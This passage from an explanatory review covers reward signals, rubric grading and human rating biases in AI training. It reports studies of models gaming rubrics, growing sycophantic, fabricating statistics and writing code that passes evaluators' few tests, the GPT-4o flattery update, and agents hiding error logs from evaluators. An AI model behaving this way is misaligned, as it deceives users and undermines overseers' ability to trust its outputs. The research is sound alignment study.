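Review B satisfies every criterion but exaggerates the main benefit tenfold. The grader has made no mistake, because the first criterion requires only a figure. Training on these scores would favour reviews like B.

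The developer could add a penalty of weight 5 for a wrong figure. Under a common version of the formula, a review earns those 5 points by avoiding the error. Review A then scores 16/20, or 0.80, and B scores 15/20, or 0.75. But this works only if the grader has the right figure to check against. If it misses the error, B still scores 1.00. The scores depend on the weights too, which express value judgements. Researchers can also try to infer these judgements from an evaluator's overall verdicts.

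### How models exploit rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied both ways a rubric can fail: the grader may apply it wrongly, or the rubric may omit something important. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models then checked the graders' decisions.

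Before training, the stronger grader agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weaker one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Compared with human experts, the panel's members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to satisfied and unsatisfied criteria. Experts agree with one another to about the same degree, so even a narrow criterion can be disputed.

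Training widened the gap between the weak grader and the panel. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of these criteria early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

The graders made three main kinds of mistake, in similar proportions. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, that implied what they should have stated, or that covered the right topic without making the required point. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but in nearly the same proportions. In about a third of all cases, a criterion had two parts and the response satisfied only one, so splitting such criteria might prevent many of these errors.

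The second problem persisted with the stronger grader. After the model was trained with this grader on medical questions, three judges using the rubric preferred its response to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

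The judges without a rubric were also AI models, and they might have disliked responses just for being long. But the trained model's responses also contained more incorrect claims, so length does not seem to be the whole explanation.

The rubrics probably encouraged this behaviour. About 90% of their weight rewarded responses for including something, and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. HealthBench's rubrics are less lopsided, at 76% and 23%. A rubric can easily list facts that should appear, but nobody can list every way a response might mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the balance would help, and they trained each version only once.

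Several groups are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This may make the rubric harder to game, but it cannot add a consideration that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors.

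### What the evaluator no longer sees

Each way of making the task smaller removes something from the evaluator's view.

| What the developer splits | What the evaluator judges | What she no longer sees | What may get past her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The material | A summary of one piece | The whole | A theme spread across a book |
| The reasoning | One step | The outcome | A sensible-looking plan that turns out badly |
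| The standard | One rule or criterion | Considerations nobody listed | A complete answer with a wrong figure |

Developers may hide the outcome deliberately. An AI assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues argue that rewarding each action on its own merits removes this incentive, because later changes in what users want no longer affect the reward for earlier actions.

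Process-based feedback requires evaluators to understand each action. A developer can measure a computer chip's size and power consumption without knowing how to design one, but judging each design decision takes an expert. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend outcome-based feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process-based feedback elsewhere. No such measure exists for the screening review when its authors submit it, because the effects of a screening programme may take years to appear.

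A developer can keep asking a general question alongside the specific ones, as Glaese and colleagues did, to find considerations that nobody listed. But evaluators may still judge the whole badly, and training on their overall verdicts can make a model more convincing without making it more correct. It may be safer to use the general question to look for gaps in the rules, and to check any new concern separately before adding it to the reward.

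## Measured biases in human ratings and their effect on trained models

People comparing two answers respond to quality, but they also tend to favour the answer that is longer, contains bold text, sounds confident or agrees with the user. Most of these preferences are small, but a model trained on people's choices can learn and greatly exaggerate them.

### Length and formatting

*JudgmentBench* (2026) contains the most direct recent test of length bias. The researchers built pairs of outputs in which one was better, and people chose the better one 66.9% of the time. But the better output was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so people could have been responding to either quality or length. The researchers then reversed the lengths and had 12 of the annotators judge pairs they had already seen. Across 300 judgements, the best outputs' share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

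Because length helped the best outputs the first time and hurt them the second time, the average of the two figures, 57.0%, estimates how often they would win if length favoured neither side. By this estimate, about two-thirds of their original 20-point lead over 50% came from length. This assumes that reversing the lengths did not change the quality of the outputs.

Votes by members of the public show weaker effects. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses Compar:IA, a French website where people compare answers from two AI models. Answers with more bold text had 20.4% higher odds of winning when the analysis included only formatting, and 11.0% higher odds when it also included length and vocabulary. Longer answers had 8.3% higher odds, which would raise an even chance of winning to only 52%. These figures are correlations, and longer answers tend to contain more formatting and may also contain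 more useful information.

Even a mild preference for length can decide a ranking when the systems are close. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the emojis that eight AI systems produced for the same sentences. Systems that produced more emojis tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The best system outscored the worst by about as much as two extra emojis would add to a score. When the researchers compared only outputs with equal numbers of emojis, the sixth-placed system moved to first and the last-placed system to fourth. The three raters' rankings hardly agreed, and some raters favoured length more than others. Averaging their scores hid these differences.

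### Agreement with the user

Agreement is harder to classify as a bias, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated justified agreement from sycophancy by having an AI grader record whether each user's claim was valid and rate each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. In two checks, the grader matched human labels of whether agreement was inappropriate about 92% and 93% of the time. The researchers then applied it to three datasets of human choices between responses.

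| Collection | Who chose | Preferred response agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred response agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they were the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

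People leaned towards agreement in all three collections, but often most strongly where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the preference for agreement was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, it was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and 23.4 in Chatbot Arena, while annotators for Community Alignment slightly preferred the response that agreed less (−2.3). The effect of stakes was also inconsistent. As they rose from low to high, the preference for agreement roughly doubled in Chatbot Arena but nearly vanished in HH-RLHF.

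These results weaken the explanation that models flatter users because people generally reward flattery, but the data may still be harmful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on many conversations in which the user was right might learn that agreement itself earns a reward, and keep agreeing when the user is wrong.

An earlier study of HH-RLHF also found a modest effect. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. They estimated that no feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, and truthfulness also helped. Together the features predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing,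 while a reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people would prefer a persuasive falsehood to a correction. They collected 266 misconceptions and gave crowdworkers two responses to each, one that explained why the user was wrong and one that convincingly agreed. The crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

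The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which had learned partly from human ratings, had the same weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the agreeing response to a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it preferred the agreeing response to a correction without one 95% of the time. Each agreeing response was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so the test measures how well these judges resist very convincing flattery rather than how often they encounter it.

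### A confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to vary the tone of models' answers. One instruction was to respond as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers checked about 60 of the answers in each tone more carefully themselves.

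| Tone | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers rated the assertive answers as the most accurate, although the researchers found the most errors in them. The researchers' samples were small, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. The crowdworkers found more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

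This result matters for decomposition because the crowdworkers were already answering a narrow question, about factual errors only, and tone still influenced them. In another test, people rated an answer that belonged to a different prompt. The answer was irrelevant but no less accurate, yet they marked it as containing more factual errors. An overall impression can therefore affect each part of a judgement, which is the problem Kahneman's separate interview scores were meant to reduce.

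Overall ratings were no better at detecting errors. Factual mistakes lowered an answer's score much less than a refusal to answer did. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, even though they came from different groups of people. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether confidence made answers seem good or good answers seemed more confident.

### Shared working conditions

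All of these biases concern something in the answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that the evaluator's own state could also matter, and set out a framework for testing this. For example, people who have spent weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort over ones that ask questions or suggest help. Many evaluators could shift in the same direction, because they often work for the same few contractors, with the same schedules and distressing material.

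If a fraction $f$ of judgements come from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by $\delta$, the overall share of judgements favouring that response rises by $f\delta$. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use made-up values of 20% for $f$ and 15 percentage points for $\delta$, which turn an even split into 53% to 47%. Hiring more people to work under the same conditions would not reduce this three-point shift.

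Shared conditions would also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If $N$ evaluators work in groups of $n$, and the correlation between judgements within a group is $\rho$, they provide as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent evaluators. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 is worth only about 48.

The usual quality checks would miss this bias, as they miss others that evaluators share. Evaluators under the same strain may agree with one another, and a reward model that has learned their bias will score well when developers test it on more judgements from the same workforce.

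Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no data for their framework, but they describe a pilot study that would measure the emotional style of three versions of one open model on 200 prompts. The pilot would test whether their measures are reliable, but not whether evaluators' working conditions caused any differences. The evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that the strain carries over into comparisons of AI responses. To find out whether evaluators' preferences change with exposure to distressing material, researchers would need records that AI companies and their contractors keep private.

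### How training enlarges a small bias

A shift of three points may seem too small to matter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes such a bias larger. They start from the usual objective, which rewards high scores but penalises distance from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

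Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained model, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The optimisation strength $\beta$ is the inverse of the penalty weight $\tau$ in the first section, so a larger $\beta$ lets the model move further in pursuit of reward. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

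$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

The scaling factor $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's responses.

Now let $g$ be 1 if a response shows some behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief, and 0 if it does not. Shapira and colleagues proved that training changes the frequency of the behaviour by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

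The behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with the exponential of the reward across the starting model's responses. The starting model must already show the behaviour sometimes, because this kind of training only reweights responses the model could already give.

Suppose 30% of the starting model's responses endorse a false belief, and each of these earns 0.5 more reward than a response that corrects it. After training, the share that endorse the belief is

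$$\frac{0.3\,e^{0.5\beta}}{0.3\,e^{0.5\beta}+0.7}$$

This is 41% at strength 1 and 76% at strength 4. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.5 means evaluators choose the endorsing response 62% of the time. The table compares this rate with the 53% from the example of evaluators under strain, and with the rate for evaluators who usually prefer the correction.

| How often evaluators choose the endorsing response | Reward gap | Share after training, strength 1 | Strength 4 | Strength 10 |
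|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | −0.5 | 21% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 53% | 0.12 | 33% | 41% | 59% |
| 62% | 0.5 | 41% | 76% | 98% |

Training with the same objective spreads the behaviour if evaluators slightly favour it and removes it if they slightly disfavour it. Even the three-point shift raises the share of endorsing responses from 30% to 59% if the optimisation is strong enough.

The example gives all endorsing responses the same reward. When rewards vary, the exponential gives the highest ones the most influence. Suppose every endorsing response earns 1, while 95% of corrections earn 0 and the remaining 5%, the excellent ones, earn 3. Endorsement earns more on average, and at strength 1 its share rises from 30% to 37%. At strength 2 its share falls to 13%, because the few excellent corrections now outweigh all other responses. A developer who compares only average rewards could therefore wrongly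 predict that endorsement will increase.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models trained on human comparisons favour responses that support a user's mistake. They used factual questions where the user either adds a mistaken guess or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that supported the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the supporting responses scored higher on average than the corrections.

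The researchers then generated several responses to each prompt with a different model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates increased, the chosen response was sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward model favoured endorsement and less often on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

Part of the measured gap may come from style. The researchers used different instructions to obtain the two sets of responses, and the supporting ones may have sounded more encouraging or certain. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that this could raise their scores regardless of agreement. The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and companies' own may behave differently.

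Sharma and colleagues found mixed results with Claude 2's reward model. When they used it to select among up to 32 responses, the selected responses became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly repeated users' mistakes and tailored its feedback to what they liked. It was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed too.

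Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the responses, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer responses that share it. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, Chatbot Arena users, who vote on answers to their own questions, showed by far the strongest preference for agreement on invalid moral claims. But across all claims, the preference was slightly stronger in HH-RLHF, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

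### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derived a correction, which subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from making such responses more common is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among endorsing responses and $m_0$ is the average among correcting ones. In the example with a reward gap of 0.5, the penalty is exactly 0.5 at every strength, and the share of endorsing responses stays at 30%. Of all the models that endorse false beliefs no more often than the starting model, this one is closest to the model that ordinary training would produce. In that sense, the penalty gives up as little as possible of what training achieves. It does not reduce the sycophancy that was there at the start.

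They analysed this correction only in theory, and did not train a model with it or measure whether it would make responses worse in other respects. They cite an earlier study in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model selected the best of several responses. The method also requires a detector that can recognise both a false belief in the prompt and agreement in the response. Agreement is often implicit, as when a response answers a loaded question without challenging its premise. A model trained against an unreliable detector could learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

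### Learning to convince evaluators

Sycophancy depends on what the user believes, but a model can also learn to make wrong answers look right to anyone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary training, without any instruction to deceive. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs.

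For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments in the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues, and the other on general preferences in Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check programs. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests available. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) nearly as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

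The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge model answers from before and after training. These evaluators didn't know which answers were which, and had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
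|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, although the models had barely become more correct. The last column includes only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different set of failed tasks cannot explain the increase there. Evaluators were also no less careful with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on programs from the trained model. Depending on the experiment, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more mistakes with the trained model.

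After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. Before training, the model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which exposed the error. In one case after training, it supported a wrong answer with fabricated economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. One faulty program passed every test that evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The version the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluators' first test. In effect, the evaluators had replaced the hard question of whether a program was correct with the easier one of whether it passed a few tests, and the model had learned to pass those tests.

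Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate and misled evaluators much less often when they were wrong, so the flawed reward is the likely cause. A method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity had almost perfectly detected faulty code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with the flawed reward.

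The experiment used small models from 2023 and strict time limits, and evaluators judged each answer only as a whole. More time, better tools or more detailed questions might have reduced the effect. But a developer who checks a few answers by hand also has limited time and could be misled in the same way.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing the update. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

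OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as writing that the changes in the update had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". A few days earlier, OpenAI had also concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum.

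*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's automated evaluations before the release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Testers' instructions covered tone and style but did not mention sycophancy. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a trial had responded well.

The case shows that sycophancy can pass a leading developer's tests and reach a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used each week. Users' approval is a poor test for sycophancy, since people who enjoy flattery will approve of a model that flatters them. The case also fits the theory of Shapira and colleagues, in which giving more weight to a signal that favours agreement produces more agreement.

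The OpenAI case does not show how much the thumbs-up data contributed. OpenAI made several changes at once, and its explanation is a judgement about their combined effect rather than a comparison of models trained with and without the new signal. The signal also came from users reacting to their own conversations, so the case is weak evidence about paid evaluators who follow written instructions. This failure came to light because it was obvious enough for users to complain. They might not have complained about a model that had learned to make wrong answers more convincing, like those of Wen and colleagues.

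One case is also not enough to show that human ratings are the main source of sycophancy in other models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two further sources. They trained a small model with AI judges whose scoring instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when it was trained with instructions that played those values down, although the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. They also found that, without any training, placing a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

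## Theory: what biased choices can reveal about values

Researchers could measure the biases in human ratings because they could compare the ratings with a reference, such as a list of known misconceptions or a full set of program tests. Nobody has such a reference for how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one death from cancer. A developer who wants to know Ben's view has to infer it from what he chooses and says. The developer sees only these choices, which depend both on what Ben wants and on his *planner*, the rule that turns his wants into choices, including every bias, false belief and lapse of attention.

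### One choice, four explanations

Computer scientists call the task of inferring wants from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. They usually assume a planner in advance, for example that people choose what they value most, apart from random slips. The Bradley–Terry formula behind most reward models makes this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without it. They represent a person as

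$$p(R) = \pi$$

The *reward function* $R$ gives each action's value to her in each situation. The planner $p$ turns those values into behaviour, and the *policy* $\pi$ lists what she would do in every situation. The observer already knows $\pi$ perfectly, so observing more of her behaviour cannot help.

A person's behaviour alone cannot show what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

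Suppose an evaluator called Carla compares pairs of answers and always picks the longer one. Four explanations fit:

| What Carla wants | How she chooses | Value to her of the longer answer | Value to her of the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Picks what she values more | 1 | 0 |
| Short answers | Always picks what she values less | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing in particular | Picks the longer answer regardless | 0 | 0 |
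| Accurate answers, which here are the shorter ones | Mistakes length for accuracy | 0 | 1 |

An AI system should give her long answers if the first explanation is right and short ones if the second or fourth is. If the third is right, the length doesn't matter. Her choices don't support the fourth explanation over the others, though most people would suspect it after reading about length bias.

The developer cannot guarantee a small loss either. If each answer could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to Carla, her largest possible loss is 2. Tossing a coin limits her expected loss to 1, and no other strategy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever an AI system does, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

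Asking Carla what she wants does not solve the problem, because her reply is also behaviour. If she says she cares about accuracy, we would naturally believe her, and in doing so we would assume something about how her words relate to her wants.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule does not let us reject the idea that Carla always picks what she values less. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

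Their first premise is that any planner and reward function that fit Carla must together generate her behaviour, so the program for the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Their second premise is that some absurd explanations are barely longer than that shortest program. In one, she wants nothing and simply behaves this way. In another, she wants at every moment to do exactly what she does, and in a third, she wants the opposite and always fails. If the shortest program for everything Carla would ever do took a million bits, each of these might take a million and fifty.

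The third premise is that a sensible explanation needs more information, because it has to specify how far each of her decisions fell short of what she wanted. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation must give the size of each effect and treat it as a mistake, but treat paying more for better chocolate as a preference. People disagree about which choices are mistakes, both between and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that behaviour alone does not contain this information. They offer the third premise as a conjecture, but they prove the second for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

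Another of their arguments does not need the conjecture. If we take any explanation of Carla's behaviour, reverse all her preferences, and give her a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever she wants, her behaviour stays the same and the program grows by a few symbols at most. Simplicity therefore hardly helps us tell whether Carla has the original preferences or the reversed ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs a *normative assumption*, which is a belief about which preferences are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that nobody could derive from observation alone. One example is "People usually choose what they value more." Another is "Someone who changes her mind after learning a relevant fact was mistaken before." They see the need for such an assumption as a case of David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from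 facts about what is.

### Replies to the argument

The third premise is the easiest to attack. Perhaps the shortest program for a person's behaviour gives her goals and has her pursue them imperfectly, because brains work roughly like that. The absurd explanations would then have to contain this program, which would make them slightly longer than the sensible one. To rule this out, one must show that the sensible explanation is more complicated than every other way of producing the behaviour, not just that it is complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann can answer that the sensible explanation contains extra information about which choices are mistakes, and that centuries of work on rationality have produced no short procedure for recovering that information from behaviour. This is some evidence for their conjecture, but far from a proof.

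Two explanations of Carla can agree about everything she does, and everything she would do in other circumstances, and still call for opposite answers from an AI system. Physical theories that agree to this extent are equally useful for prediction. This difference answers another possible objection, that the argument would also show that Occam's razor fails in physics, where it works well, because a physicist could "explain" the universe with a single law that lists every event.

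The reversal argument also has a weakness. Under the standard mathematical version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits would make the reversed Carla about a thousand times less likely. However, it isn't obvious whether the original or the reversed Carla takes more bits to describe. A program might store a list of things that Carla avoids and have her minimise them. Read literally, this program describes a person who wants everything on the list and always fails to get it.

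Another reply is to look inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that can lose only to one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he has the winning hand. Her action is the same either way, but her reasoning differs, so someone who could read it could tell which she wants. They would first have to know which brain activity represents the odds and which represents Bob's manner.

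The most important reply in practice is that people constantly infer what others want and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share normative assumptions, and a few modest ones might be enough for AI. The usual assumption in training already rules out the Carla who always picks what she values less and the Carla who wants nothing, but it also implies that the Carla who mistakes length for accuracy wants long answers.

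### Telling a bias from a different world

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether an observer could detect a bias in a person's perception, assuming the person wants good outcomes and learns sensibly from what she perceives. In their model, the person chooses repeatedly between options whose success rates she does not know. She updates her beliefs after each result and usually picks the option that seems best, but occasionally tries the others. The observer sees her choices but not the results.

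Her bias is *static* if it does not depend on what she believes. She perceives a success as a success with probability $u$, and a failure as a success with probability $v$. An option with a true success rate of $\mu$ then appears to her to succeed at the rate

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

| Successes she perceives as successes | Failures she perceives as successes | Option A appears to succeed | Option B appears to succeed |
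|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80% (true rate) | 40% (true rate) |
| 90% | 30% | 78% | 54% |
| 30% | 90% | 42% | 66% |

Biechy and colleagues prove that the person in the second row chooses exactly as an unbiased person would if the options really succeeded 78% and 54% of the time. This holds if both people start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule. Any test that uses only choices must therefore be wrong at least half the time about one of the two people. In simulations, classifiers given up to 800 choices per person were right 50% of the time.

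The bias in the second row is fairly harmless, because she still comes to favour A. In the third row she comes to favour B, as happens whenever $v$ is greater than $u$. An AI system that takes her choices at face value will then learn to give her the option that fails more often.

The same reasoning applies beyond this model. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that would produce identical records of a person but differ in which action is best for her. A procedure that uses only the records picks each action with the same probability in both worlds, so it must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Longer records do not help, but a reliable statement from the person could, as could an intervention or a good reason to rule out one of the worlds.

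In the model of Biechy and colleagues, the difficulty arises because the observer does not know the true success rates. Someone who knew that A succeeds 80% of the time and B 40% would notice that a person settling on B had made a mistake. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in economics. An observer cannot work out a person's preferences, her beliefs and how much she cares about the future from her choices alone, but knowing one of these helps to identify the others. For example, if a player serving in a game clearly wants to win, an observer can infer from her choices what she believes about her serves.

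### Exposing a bias by intervening

Biechy and colleagues also studied confirmation bias, in which perception does depend on belief. The more confident their simulated person is in an option, the more likely she is to perceive its failures as successes, so she can get stuck with a worse option. In one simulation, people began by favouring an option that succeeded half the time over one that succeeded 80% of the time. They got stuck with the worse option in 1,824 of 4,000 runs.

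An observer can detect this kind of bias by replacing the real results of the favoured option with a series of failures. Suppose two people both start out thinking that the option succeeds 83% of the time. After 16 failures, the unbiased person's estimate has fallen to 23%, and she will probably switch. The biased person, who perceives all 16 as successes, raises his estimate to 95% and carries on. In simulations with this starting point, 16 forced failures separated the two almost completely. When the observer had to wait for people to pick the option themselves, separating them took 27 rounds.

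However, these simulations used an extreme bias. With the settings Biechy and colleagues chose, the biased person initially recognises a failure about three times in 10,000. As the bias weakens, the two people's choices become harder to tell apart.

The test can also fail completely for a static bias. Someone who overlooks half of all successes but never mistakes a failure for a success will see forced failures as failures, just as an unbiased person would, so her reaction does not reveal her bias. Someone who perceives 30% of failures as successes will still perceive some successes when every outcome is a forced failure. This could in principle distinguish her from an unbiased person, but Biechy and colleagues leave open how well a test could exploit the difference. If the alternative appears to succeed 54% of the time, both people would soon switch to it anyway. Biechy and colleagues also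 leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

Few people would put up with 16 failures in a row, and Biechy and colleagues want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests that people have agreed to, with counter-evidence they can verify. For instance, a developer could mix reviews with known errors into an evaluator's work and see whether she lowers her opinion of the system that supposedly wrote them. The acceptable rate of false alarms can't be tested this way, because nobody can plant an answer that is known to be wrong.

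Interventions work here because the model assumes that the person wants successes. They do not refute Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, in which the observer already knows how the person would react to any intervention.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An unbiased evaluator can still reward the wrong behaviour if she cannot see everything the AI system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can hide error messages, so an empty log might mean either that it hid a failure or that it never tried.

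Suppose a working installation is worth 10 to her, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −8 (because it is harder to fix) and no attempt 0. The installation works half the time. When the log is empty, she thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so an empty log is worth −0.8 to her on average.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
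| Installs openly | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.8 |

Ordinary training would teach the agent to hide errors. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to suspect a hidden failure behind more than 62.5% of empty logs.

Lang and colleagues prove that when the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator differs from the truly best behaviour, it has at least one of two faults. With *deceptive inflation*, the system makes the evaluator overestimate its work more than the truly best system would. With *overjustification*, it sacrifices real value so that she underestimates its work less. A doctoral student does this by spending the whole weekly meeting defending last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next week's. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

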